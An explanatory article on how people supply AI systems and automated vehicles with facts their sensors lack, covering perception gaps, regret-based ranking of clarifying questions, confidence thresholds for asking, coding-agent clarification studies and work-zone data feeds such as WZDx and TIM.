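# Channels through which humans tell AI systems what they cannot sense

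## What a human input channel is and what it is for

A human input channel is any way for a person to give facts or warnings to an automated system that is already in use. The system may be a driverless car, an aircraft's flight software, a search robot or a program that carries out office tasks. Engineers build these channels because people often know things that are relevant to a system's next decision but that the system cannot detect.

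A planned road closure is a simple case. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Weekend Freeway Travel Advisory* (2026) announced that the northbound on-ramp to Interstate 17 at Deer Valley Road, in the Phoenix area, would close for a widening project from 11:30 p.m. on Sunday 19 April until mid-June. An hour before the closure, a car at the ramp with flawless cameras could have recorded only an open ramp. If software had planned a trip at 11:00 p.m. that reached the ramp at 11:40, the trip would have been impossible, and better cameras would not have helped. Someone had to give the car the road agency's information. Such failures do occur. On that same Sunday, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix five times, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The Arizona agency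 also warned that its listed times might change, so a message that supplies a missing fact can itself be wrong.

### Perception gaps

The ramp closure is an example of a perception gap, which is a fact that matters to the system's decision but that its sensors, records and training do not provide. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built planning tasks in which a person holds facts that are absent from an AI agent's records. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but the records show neither time. Only vehicle 1's deadline changes which plan is best. The agent loses nothing by not knowing vehicle 2's deadline, so that deadline is not a perception gap in the sense used here.

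Five kinds of gap come up again and again.

**The fact is out of sensor range.** A controller's radar display can show an aircraft that clouds hide from a pilot or a drone's camera. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA, 2026) glossary for pilots and controllers lists traffic advisories, weather, and bird activity among the extra information that controllers offer.

**The fact is about the future.** The Deer Valley ramp is an example. The lead time can be short. The Arizona Department of Transportation (2022) announced on a Tuesday that a ramp between two Phoenix freeways would close at seven that evening.

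**Nobody wrote the fact down.** In the ride-planning task, the operator has a standing rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes, but the records don't include it. In software, an engineer may know that a monthly billing job still reads from an old database, while the inventory lists that database as unused and a clean-up program is about to delete it.

**The fact has changed since someone recorded it.** The records in the ride-planning task have vehicle 1 returning at 11:40, but today it must return at 10:00. Tang and colleagues attribute such changes to accidents, new information and updates that nobody has entered yet, and they treat incorrect records as a separate problem. Outdated and incorrect records look much alike within the system because both contain plausible values. An outdated entry may have a date, though, which gives the software some reason to check it.

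**The fact concerns what someone intends.** Radar shows an aircraft's position and heading, but not what the pilot means to do next. Controllers therefore have a stock phrase, "advise intentions", which FAA (2024), an earlier edition of the glossary, defines as "Tell me what you plan to do." An agent can also not know what its own client wants. Of the hidden facts in the tasks that Tang and colleagues built, 9% changed the goal of the plan, 48% changed a number, 25% added a rule and 18% took something out of use.

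One fact can fall under two headings. The closure was a future event when the agency announced it, and a week later it was a change missing from last month's map. The sorting is still useful to a builder because the alternatives to a human channel differ by kind. A longer-range sensor may close the first gap, and better record-keeping may close the third and fourth. Intentions and plans can usually be learned only from the people who hold them or from the schedules those people write.

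### The Advice Taker

The idea of improving a program by telling it things is almost as old as artificial intelligence research. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. It would add conclusions that were statements to its premises and carry out those that were imperatives. A person could then change what the program did by adding a sentence, with little or no knowledge of how the program worked inside.

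McCarthy was arguing against the learning programs of the day. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust the weights it gave to features of a position and avoid a move that had lost before, but no program then proposed could have discovered an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy thought a program able to learn such a principle "must first be capable of being told it". The paper proposes the Advice Taker but reports no working system.

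*Tell me when and why to do it!* (Cantrell, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2012) describes a working robot that can learn a new action from spoken instructions. In the paper's scenario, the robot is searching a building too dangerous for people. It has a routine for entering rooms through open doors but none for closed ones, so it skips the closed rooms, which are the most likely to hold victims. The operator then learns that the fire alarm has unlatched every door. Without an input channel, the operator would have to let the robot keep skipping those rooms or shut it down and reprogram it. Instead, the operator tells the robot that if it is at a closed door and pushes it one meter, it will be in the room. The software splits this sentence into a condition (being at a closed door), an action (pushing it one meter) and a result (being in the room). It uses a stored rule that every door connects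 to some room to work out what "the room" refers to. The planner can then use the new action immediately.

That robot needed a parser trained on labeled phrases from a narrow domain. A tool-using agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running software, searching or calling other programs) accepts the same sentence in ordinary English. Giving a machine a fact has become much easier since 2012, but a better parser does not settle whether the machine should rely on the fact or whether anyone will think to supply it.

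### Who starts the exchange, and who decides

Two choices shape every channel, and one is who starts the exchange. The system may request a fact it lacks from a person, or a person or agency may send an unrequested warning.

Requests take up human attention only when the system needs it, and the answer arrives in a form the system can use. But the system must first detect that something is missing, which can fail, as in the ramp case, where nothing about an open ramp prompts software to ask. Unrequested warnings cover facts the system would never have asked about, but they require somebody who knows that the system exists, what it needs, and how to reach it, and who has the time. According to the FAA glossary, US air traffic controllers give traffic advisories only as far as their higher-priority duties allow, so silence may mean that there is no traffic or that the controller is busy.

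The other choice is who makes the decision. An advisory informs the system and leaves the decision to it, while the system is expected to obey a command. Aviation makes the same distinction. The FAA defines an advisory as advice and information to assist pilots, whereas an instruction such as "go around" requires the pilot to break off the landing.

McCarthy's 1959 paper compares imperative and declarative sentences as ways to instruct a machine. McCarthy wrote that imperatives are faster to carry out and assume no previous knowledge in the machine. Declarative sentences let the machine combine a new fact with the facts it already has, depend less on the order in which they arrive, and require the speaker to know less about the machine's current state. Commands and advisories differ in much the same way. A dispatcher must know where a car is to order it to turn left, but not to report that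 a ramp is closed. The comparison is imperfect because McCarthy was sorting sentences by grammar, while advisories and commands differ in authority. A designer may program the car to treat "The ramp is closed" as binding even though it is a statement of fact.

Crossing the two choices gives four types of channel:

| | Advisory: the system decides | Command: the system is expected to obey |
|---|---|---|
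| **Request: the system asks** | A driverless car asks a remote worker what an object is. A tool-using agent asks which database is in use. | A tool-using agent asks for permission to delete a file and must accept a refusal. A pilot asks for clearance to land. |
| **Unrequested warning: a person or agency speaks first** | A road agency publishes a ramp closure. A controller reports nearby traffic. | A controller orders a landing aircraft to go around. A fleet operator orders every car off the freeway. |

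Vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages, sent digitally between a vehicle and road equipment or a road agency, mostly belong in the lower left cell. For example, a roadside unit that broadcasts the position of a work zone gives passing cars information but does not control how they drive.

Remote assistance is harder to classify. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, NTSB, defines it in a note as "information or advice provided to an ADS-equipped vehicle in driverless operation" by a human in another place. ADS stands for automated driving system. The definition comes from J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. The person giving remote assistance does not steer. Operating the steering and brakes from afar,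 for instance with a joystick, is called remote driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine.

In the case that prompted the note, a car's software made a request and a human replied with an advisory. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car's software asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past it. There was no crash. The car's sensors had detected the bus, since the car had already stopped for it, but the software was unsure whether the bus's signals were active. A perception gap can also be this kind of uncertainty about something the sensors have detected.

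Officially, the agent in Michigan gave information and the car decided, but the definitions in use are looser. An industry guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2023), describes guidance, suggestions and recommendations, all advisory. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving and urgent safety interventions from remote assistance but allows it to include "revised goals and/or tasks", and a revised goal is closer to a command than to advice. The SAE magazine also describes the remote worker as sending the vehicle instructions. When judging such a service, it is better to ignore the label and check, for each type of message, whether the vehicle's software can decline it.

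### How far to believe a report

A system that receives advisories needs some measure of how good they are. Two rates describe a source. The hit rate is how often the source reports a condition when it is present, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports the condition when it is absent. Suppose that an operator compares a road agency's closure notices for one ramp with what its cars found there over 100 nights:

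| | Ramp shut | Ramp open |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice of closure** | 18 nights | 8 nights |
| **No notice** | 2 nights | 72 nights |

The ramp was shut on 20 nights and the agency gave notice of 18 of these closures, a hit rate of 90%. The ramp was open on 80 nights and the agency wrongly announced a closure on 8 of them, perhaps because rain had put off the work, which makes a false-alarm rate of 10%. Even with these rates, only 18 of the 26 notices were right, so when a car receives a notice, there is about a 69% chance that the ramp is shut. The absence of a notice is better evidence, since the ramp was open on 72 of the 74 nights without one, or 97%.

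Trust calibration means matching the weight given to a source to how often that source is right. Software that treats every notice as certain will make 8 needless detours in the 100 nights, and software that ignores notices will head for a shut ramp 18 times despite a correct notice. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, extends the same arithmetic to the system's own sensor readings. The decision to detour also depends on the delays involved. If a detour adds two minutes and a shut ramp adds twenty, the detour is sensible when notices are right 69% of the time.

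The vocabulary comes from research on people's trust in machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In a human input channel, the machine must instead calibrate its reliance on a person, who may be wrong. Lee and See also call trust specific when it attaches to a particular function of a machine rather than to the whole. This distinction applies to human sources too, so a road agency should have separate scores for which ramp will close and for the hour at which it will close.

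Research on machines' trust in humans is newer and less extensive than research on humans' trust in machines. In *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) observes that people more often discuss whether humans trust machines appropriately, and argues that the reverse may matter as much. The dissertation calls a machine's beliefs about how trustworthy someone is "artificial trust". Its example is a robot that finds a victim under rubble and must choose which rescuer to call, based on its records of each one's strength, speed and motivation.

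That is trust that a person will do a job well. A channel for facts needs only an estimate of whether what a person reports is true, which is easier to check. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, concede that their kind of model has no ground truth to test it against. A closure notice can be tested, because a car eventually reaches the ramp and finds it open or closed. To fill in a table like the one above, the operator needs to keep both the notice and what the car found.

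## Getting a system to ask for the facts that change its decision

Even for a modest delivery plan, a system cannot close its perception gaps by asking about everything it does not know. If each of 40 addresses has a time window, a parking rule and a customer who may have gone out, there are 120 facts to check before the first van leaves, and most of the answers would not change the routes. A fleet generates even more questions. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, driverless taxis sent remote staff more requests than they could answer promptly.

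One broad question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", cannot replace the 120 either. The person answering has to work out which facts the plan depends on, and a dispatcher who has not seen the plan can only guess.

A builder therefore needs a way to rank missing facts by their effect on the decision. Tang and colleagues provide one in Ask2Decide, the set of planning tasks that includes the two-vehicle ride example.

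### The regret of a missing fact

The method starts by assigning each plan a loss. A plan that breaks a constraint has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which its cost exceeds that of the best possible plan, capped at 1. If the best route is 100 km, a 120 km route has a loss of 0.20.

An agent that lacks a fact faces two possible problems, one in which the fact holds and one in which the records are right as they stand. It must commit to a single plan for both. The regret of the fact is the loss of the safest plan, meaning the one whose worse case is least bad:

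$$R(h\mid K)=\min_{x}\ \max\bigl(L_K(x),\ L_{K+h}(x)\bigr)$$

- $h$ is the missing fact, for example "van 1 must be back by 10:00".
- $K$ is the set of other missing facts that the agent has already learned.
- $R(h\mid K)$ is the regret of $h$ for an agent that knows the facts in $K$.
- $x$ is a plan. The minimum runs over all plans in the required format, including those that break a constraint.
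- $L_K(x)$ is the loss of plan $x$ in the problem as the records state it, corrected by the facts in $K$.
- $L_{K+h}(x)$ is the loss of the same plan once $h$ is added to that problem.

The maximum is the worse of a plan's two losses, and the minimum is the smallest such loss across plans. If the regret is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so asking about the fact cannot improve the decision.

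Suppose two vans leave a depot at 8:00 with goods for the north, east and south of a town. The northern goods are frozen, only van 1 has a freezer, and neither van can hold all three loads. Driving and unloading together take two minutes per kilometer. That leaves three plans:

| Plan | Total distance | Van 1 back | Van 2 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** van 1 north and east, van 2 south | 100 km | 10:20 | 9:00 |
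| **B:** van 1 north, van 2 east and south | 120 km | 9:40 | 10:20 |
| **C:** van 1 north and south, van 2 east | 125 km | 10:30 | 9:40 |

The records contain no return times, so the agent would choose plan A. But the dispatcher may know that van 1 must be back by 10:00. Without that deadline, the losses are 0 for plan A, 0.20 for plan B and 0.25 for plan C. With it, they are 1, 0 and 1. The worst-case losses are therefore 1, 0.20 and 1, and the regret is the smallest of these, 0.20.

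The dispatcher may also know that van 2 must be back by 10:30. The regret is zero even though this sounds just as important, because plan A brings van 2 back at 9:00 and is the best plan with or without the deadline. The regret stays at zero once the agent has learned of van 1's deadline, because plan B is then the best choice and returns van 2 at 10:20. Tang and colleagues call this a twin, a fact that has the same form as a relevant one but concerns another object and leaves the best plan unchanged.

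For van 1, there is a shortcut that needs only the cost of the best plan in each of the two problems. With $C_K$ for that cost without the fact and $C_{K+h}$ for the cost with it, the regret is

$$R(h\mid K)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{C_{K+h}-C_K}{|C_K|}\right)$$

which here gives (120 − 100) / 100 = 0.20. This ratio holds when the fact leaves the goal of the plan unchanged and only rules plans out, as a new deadline or a broken-down truck does. Every plan that meets the deadline costs at least 120 km, so it loses at least 0.20 if there turns out to be no deadline, and plan B loses exactly that. When a fact only makes more plans possible, the same formula works with the two problems swapped.

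The shortcut fails when a fact moves a time window, since some plans drop out while others become possible. It also fails when a fact changes prices. In one task, a candy maker's best possible profit at today's prices is 2,800 dollars. The profit would be 3,250 dollars if the glucose syrup price in the records were still right, but the best blend of ingredients would be the same. Not knowing the current glucose syrup price therefore causes zero regret, and no question could recover the lost 450 dollars. The true maltose price does change the best blend, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093.

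Regret also depends on what the agent already knows. In the ride-planning task, vehicle 1's return time has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows every other hidden fact. Between the same two agents, the regret for the 25-minute limit on rides rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent should therefore rerank its remaining questions after each answer, including those about facts that make no difference on their own.

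The formula requires the content of the hidden fact, which the benchmark's solver has but an agent in live operation lacks. The agent can instead try plausible values. It can suppose that each van returns an hour earlier, solve the problem again, and see whether the plan changes. A route planner could treat each ramp on its route as closed, one at a time, and recompute the trip. That would give a car a reason to ask about the Deer Valley ramp while the ramp still looked open.

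The formula also contains no probabilities, so nearly every ramp on a route would have a high regret, even though few close on a given night. If the chance that van 1 has a deadline is $p$, plan A has an expected loss of $p$ and plan B one of $0.20(1-p)$. A truthful answer removes the loss, so the question is worth the smaller of the two expected losses. At a 5% chance it is worth 0.05, or 5 km on the 100 km route, and at a 0.1% chance it is worth a tenth of a kilometer. The agent should ask only if the loss from the interruption and the wait is smaller than that. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions by regret as a natural baseline for future agents, but did not build such an agent.

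### What current models ask about

Ask2Decide has 43 tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. Twenty-four are of textbook size, and 19 are larger, with many flights, ships or home-care clients. The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, including 95 twins. The agent may question a human or simulated operator, who can send at most 15 messages. The agent is told to ask before it plans because its first plan will count. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it twice.

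Tang and colleagues ran four language models on every task with a simulated operator. They also ran each model with all the hidden facts supplied at the start, which separates failures to ask from failures to plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
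| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When facts were missing, the first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when all the facts were given. Missing information hurt every model's performance more than weak planning did. On the easy and medium tasks, the models planned almost perfectly when they had the facts, so nearly all of the drop in performance there came from facts they had not found out.

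The last two columns show how well the models aimed their questions. A model that asked without regard to its plan would learn relevant facts and twins at about the same rate. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they favored relevant facts only weakly. The operator volunteered some of these facts. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of the twins through questions that targeted them.

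GPT-6.1 Sol's weak preference for relevant facts over their twins disappeared on the 17 large tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan. Although it asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than on any of the smaller sets, it learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

All of these figures are affected by the benchmark's rule that the simulated operator answers only questions about a specific object. Asking "any other constraints?" yields nothing, and if a question covers more than three objects, the operator asks the agent to narrow it. Without this rule, an agent could collect every hidden fact with one question, and the test would measure nothing. But an experienced dispatcher might answer the broad question usefully, so the results do not predict how much a deployed agent would learn. In another respect, the tasks are easier than real work, because each hidden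 fact was written so that a specific question could uncover it. The main results also come from a single run per task, and Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as ongoing work.

An older test found a similar gap between solving and asking. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact, along with a list of possible questions. In one simple problem, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model had to ask how many she had at first. The best models chose the right question on over 90% of school mathematics problems but on only about half or fewer of the logic and block-stacking problems. Their choices were hardly better on the logic problems they could solve when no fact was missing. A plain search program, searching up to ten steps deep, chose correctly on 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the stacking ones. The models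 date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison still favors letting a solver choose the question wherever the problem has a formal model.

### How people answer

To see how people behave in the operator's role, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play it in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent in every session. The participants sent 321 replies, which were short, averaging 24 characters without spaces and punctuation.

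People differed most from a default simulated user, a language model with an ordinary prompt to play the user, after the agent had submitted a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies then, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated user left the fact out in only 7% of its replies. An agent tested against this simulated user will therefore receive corrections that real users often would not give. When a person says only "that won't work", the agent needs to ask a specific follow-up question, such as which vehicle has the problem.

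For the main results, Tang and colleagues adjusted the simulated operator to match the human sessions. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of such replies. When they questioned it about single facts, 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented. However, the human participants were not dispatchers or nurses. The researchers gave them the hidden facts as written notes and showed them whether each plan would work. Real experts must rely on memory, and may forget some facts or have others wrong.

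Rejections also make it hard to tell when a model is bad at asking. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 for the first plan to 0.62 for the last. The other three models began between 0.60 and 0.82 and ended within 0.03 of each other. The benchmark therefore scores the first plan. In a delivery office, a rejected plan causes a delay of a few minutes, but a rejection comes too late for a car that has already entered a closed ramp.

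### Asking when confidence is low

Many systems decide when to ask by a different rule: they measure their own uncertainty and request help when it passes a threshold. An influential example is KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model's raw confidence is a poor guide, since models can be confidently wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns raw confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one. It works as follows:

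1. Engineers collect example situations, 400 in the experiments. For each, the language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". A person marks the correct one.
2. The model assigns a probability to each option. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability of the correct option, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
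3. The engineers choose an acceptable failure rate, $\epsilon$. With $N$ examples, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up. For 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, this is the 341st score. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

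Suppose the 341st score is 0.80, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.08, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

The guarantee depends on the new situation being drawn from the same source as the examples. If it is, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls at or below the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%, and in those cases the correct option is in the set. This figure is an average over possible collections of examples, so Ren and colleagues used a somewhat stricter threshold to make the guarantee hold with 99% confidence for the examples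 they had.

The method works even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the robot asks more questions with a worse model. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5. Ren and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to sort toy food by a person's preferences. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps. With a simpler rule based on uncorrected probabilities, it asked at 72% of steps for about the same success rate.

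Such a threshold prompts a question only when the model is already uncertain, so it would not prompt one at a ramp that still looks open. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, that people answer faithfully, and that the robot can carry out its plans. The last assumption mattered in the kitchen, where 87% of plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of tasks. Ren and colleagues also leave out people who supply facts about the scene itself, whereas later work on robots that query human observers includes them. And because the examples must resemble the situations the robot will meet, the 85% may not hold on a night when all the traffic lights fail.

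The threshold rule needs no formal model of the task, but it counts every mistake as equally bad, whether the robot misplaces a donut or microwaves metal. The regret rule accounts for consequences and can expose a gap that the model has not detected, but only if someone can specify the problem and the kinds of facts that might be missing. A system can use both, reserving the regret calculation for the few decisions that are hard to reverse.

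### Clarifying questions in coding agents

The same idea applies to programming requests, although they rarely come with an objective that a solver can minimize. If two readings of a request lead to programs that behave differently, the difference may be worth asking about. ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, generates several programs from one request, runs them and asks about the points on which they disagree. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this produces many unnecessary questions, while methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary ones. The paper proposes searching broadly for questions whose answers would change the program's behavior, then filtering them. In tests across four coding agents with a limit of five questions, its method balanced finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than ClarifyGPT and two methods that leave the decision to the model.

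Experiments agree that asking helps when a request is incomplete. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, removed details from reports of real software faults and found that agents which could question the user performed up to 74% better than agents which could not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on the platform Upwork, each worth at least 4,000 dollars to the freelancer. The agent first questions a simulated client and then writes the software without further help. For two models, the researchers compared the share of tasks that passed every test under three conditions:

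| Model | No questions allowed | After questions | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions closed 62% of the gap for the first model and 52% for the second. The best of the nine models the study tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking its own questions.

These gains look much better than the results of Ask2Decide, partly because the set-ups differed. Li and colleagues told the agents to clarify critical details, set no limit on questions, let the client answer broad ones, and had a second model check each reply for accuracy and completeness. Under these conditions, GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing in Ask2Decide, gained 34 percentage points. Current models can evidently make good use of a source that answers accurately and as often as they ask, but they do much worse when they have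 few questions and must choose them well.

An agent can also get a fact wrong after being told it. When researchers tested agents on requirements that were missing at first but that the client later disclosed in full, the agents got about 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong. For an important fact, it is sensible to have the agent restate its understanding before it acts.

In the study's original conversations between clients and freelancers, 69% of the requirements that emerged after the initial request did so in the first quarter of the exchange. Asking early can also save work, because a fact that arrives late may force the agent to discard what it has finished.

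### When only the user can see the device

Sometimes the person does not know the fact either and has to check. A support agent can see a customer's account, for example, but only the customer can see whether the phone is in airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides access this way in 114 telephone-support tasks. The agent has tools for the company's database, and a simulated user has tools to inspect and change the settings of a simulated phone.

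The researchers also ran the tasks with an agent that controlled both sets of tools and had a written summary of the problem. Having to work through the user instead lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The drop combines several difficulties, including finding the right check, explaining it and tracking what the user has done. Success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The models date from early 2025, so the drop may well be smaller for current ones.

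Some of the tasks use a simulated 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and volunteers no information. Agents did worse with this user than with a more confident one. A system that relies on a person for facts must therefore ask about things that person can find and report. "Is there a small airplane at the top of your screen?" is more likely to get a correct answer than "Is your radio disabled?". Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated user in 16% of the conversations they checked, so not every failure in these tests is the agent's fault.

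### How often deployed agents ask, and what the logs show

Two large studies disagree on whether Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 sessions, reports that it does on complex tasks, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers sessions that open-source developers had chosen to publish, found that Claude Code asked a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%.

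Baumann and colleagues note that the agents in their data asked questions far less often than Anthropic reports, but they do not establish why. The developers they studied are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of all the sessions collected come from the toolmaker's own project. Anthropic can see all use of its product, but it relied on its own model to classify the sessions. Neither rate shows whether the agent asked at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

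The reasons an agent stops are more useful to a builder than how often it stops. According to Anthropic, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%) and clarifying vague requests (13%). When people interrupted, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A good question would probably have prevented many of these interruptions. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Not all of these objections stem from a missing fact, since an agent can have every fact and still write faulty code.

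Logs can also contain questions that do not seek a fact. In a case study of an agent that was speeding up low-level graphics-processor code, *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) counted 35 structured questions from the agent to its human partner, 24 of which offered the option of accepting the current state or stopping. When the human's own questions led to progress, they prompted measurements that the agent could have made earlier with the tools it had. Asking a person for something a program can measure takes up their time unnecessarily, so the software should check its records and instruments first.

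Asking too little costs failed plans and rework, and asking too much costs delay and attention. People who receive many pointless questions may also begin to answer without reading them, which makes the useful answers less reliable. The two faults leave different traces:

| What the logs show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The first plan fails, and a later one succeeds after a correction | Too few questions before planning |
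| People interrupt to supply facts that they knew at the start | Too few questions, or questions about the wrong things |
| Either answer would have led to the same plan | Unnecessary questions |
| The answer was already in the records, or a tool could have found it | Unnecessary questions |
| Waiting times grow and approvals arrive within a second or two | More questions than the staff can consider |
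| The agent learns relevant facts and twins equally often | Poor choice of questions |

A rise in interruptions can reflect a change in the users rather than in the agent. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, apparently because experienced users let it work alone and stepped in when something went wrong.

Two checks on stored sessions give firmer evidence. For each question the agent asked, an engineer can rerun the planner with a different plausible answer. If the plan stays the same, the question was unnecessary at that point. For each correction from a person, the engineer can add the fact to the original request and run the planner from the start. If the first plan changes, the agent missed a question worth asking.

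## Warning vehicles of hazards their sensors cannot yet see

At 65 mph, a car covers about 95 feet a second. If its cameras first detect a row of cones at 500 feet, it has about five seconds to change lanes and no time to take another route. A warning that arrives several miles earlier leaves time for both, and the car can receive it without first detecting a problem or requesting information. But the warning must pass through several people and computers, starting with the road crew, and any of them can delay or corrupt it.

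### From the road crew to the car

In an invented example, a contractor plans to resurface the two right-hand lanes of a four-lane northbound freeway, Route 9, between mileposts 12.0 and 13.5. The work will run from 10 p.m. on Tuesday 3 March 2026 until 5 a.m. the next day, local time, which is seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A few days before, the contractor's supervisor enters the closure in the road agency's computer system, and staff at the agency's traffic management center approve it. Once the cones are out that night, the supervisor confirms this by telephone, in an app, or through a connected arrow board that transmits its position when a worker switches it on.

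The agency then has to describe the closure in a form software can read. Two US formats serve as models. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a specification developed with the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), describes closures in an internet feed that navigation companies and vehicle fleets can download. The Traveler Information Message (TIM), part of SAE International's standard J2735, is a compact V2I message broadcast to vehicles on the road. It works much like an electronic road sign and consists mostly of codes for stock phrases.

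In simplified form, the Route 9 closure looks like this:

| Fact | Crew's entry | WZDx feed | TIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What** | Resurfacing | Event type "work-zone", type of work "surface-work" | Phrase codes for road construction and closed lanes |
| **Where** | Route 9, mileposts 12.0 to 13.5 | Road name, mileposts and a line of coordinates | A reference point and a line of points along the road |
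| **Direction** | Northbound | "northbound" | Direction of travel along the line |
| **Lanes** | Two right-hand lanes of four | Lanes 1 and 2 "open", lanes 3 and 4 "closed", counted from the left | Phrase codes, or the width of the marked strip |
| **Start** | 10 p.m., 3 March | 2026-03-04T05:00:00Z | Minute 89,580 of 2026 |
| **End** | 5 a.m., 4 March | 2026-03-04T12:00:00Z | Duration of 420 minutes |
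| **Source** | Contractor's supervisor, for the state agency | Identifier of the agency's data system | Message identifier, with a digital signature around the message |
| **Version** | Planned, then confirmed on site | Time of last update, and marks for a verified start and end | A counter that goes up when the content changes |

Each field prevents a mistake. Southbound cars would receive a false alarm without the direction, and a car could not determine whether to move left or leave the freeway without the lanes. The times are especially easy to misread because both columns on the right use UTC. A program that read 05:00 as local time would treat the road as clear all night and mark the closure as starting at 5 a.m., when the crew plans to reopen the lanes.

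The two formats also reach different vehicles. A fleet operator can download the feed and plan around the closure before a trip begins, but must know that the feed exists and match its coordinates to the fleet's own map. A roadside unit that broadcasts a TIM reaches any suitably equipped vehicle that passes. Its radio covers only a short stretch of road, though, so the warning may arrive after the vehicle has passed the last exit before the closure. An agency can create both formats from the same record, so staff don't have to type the closure twice.

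### Delays, changes and cancellation

Even a correct warning takes time to arrive. Suppose the supervisor confirms the closure five minutes after the crew sets out the cones, the agency publishes a new feed every minute, and the fleet downloads it every five minutes. The fleet may then receive the confirmation up to 11 minutes after the cones go out. If one of its cars passes the site every four minutes, two or three may arrive in that time.

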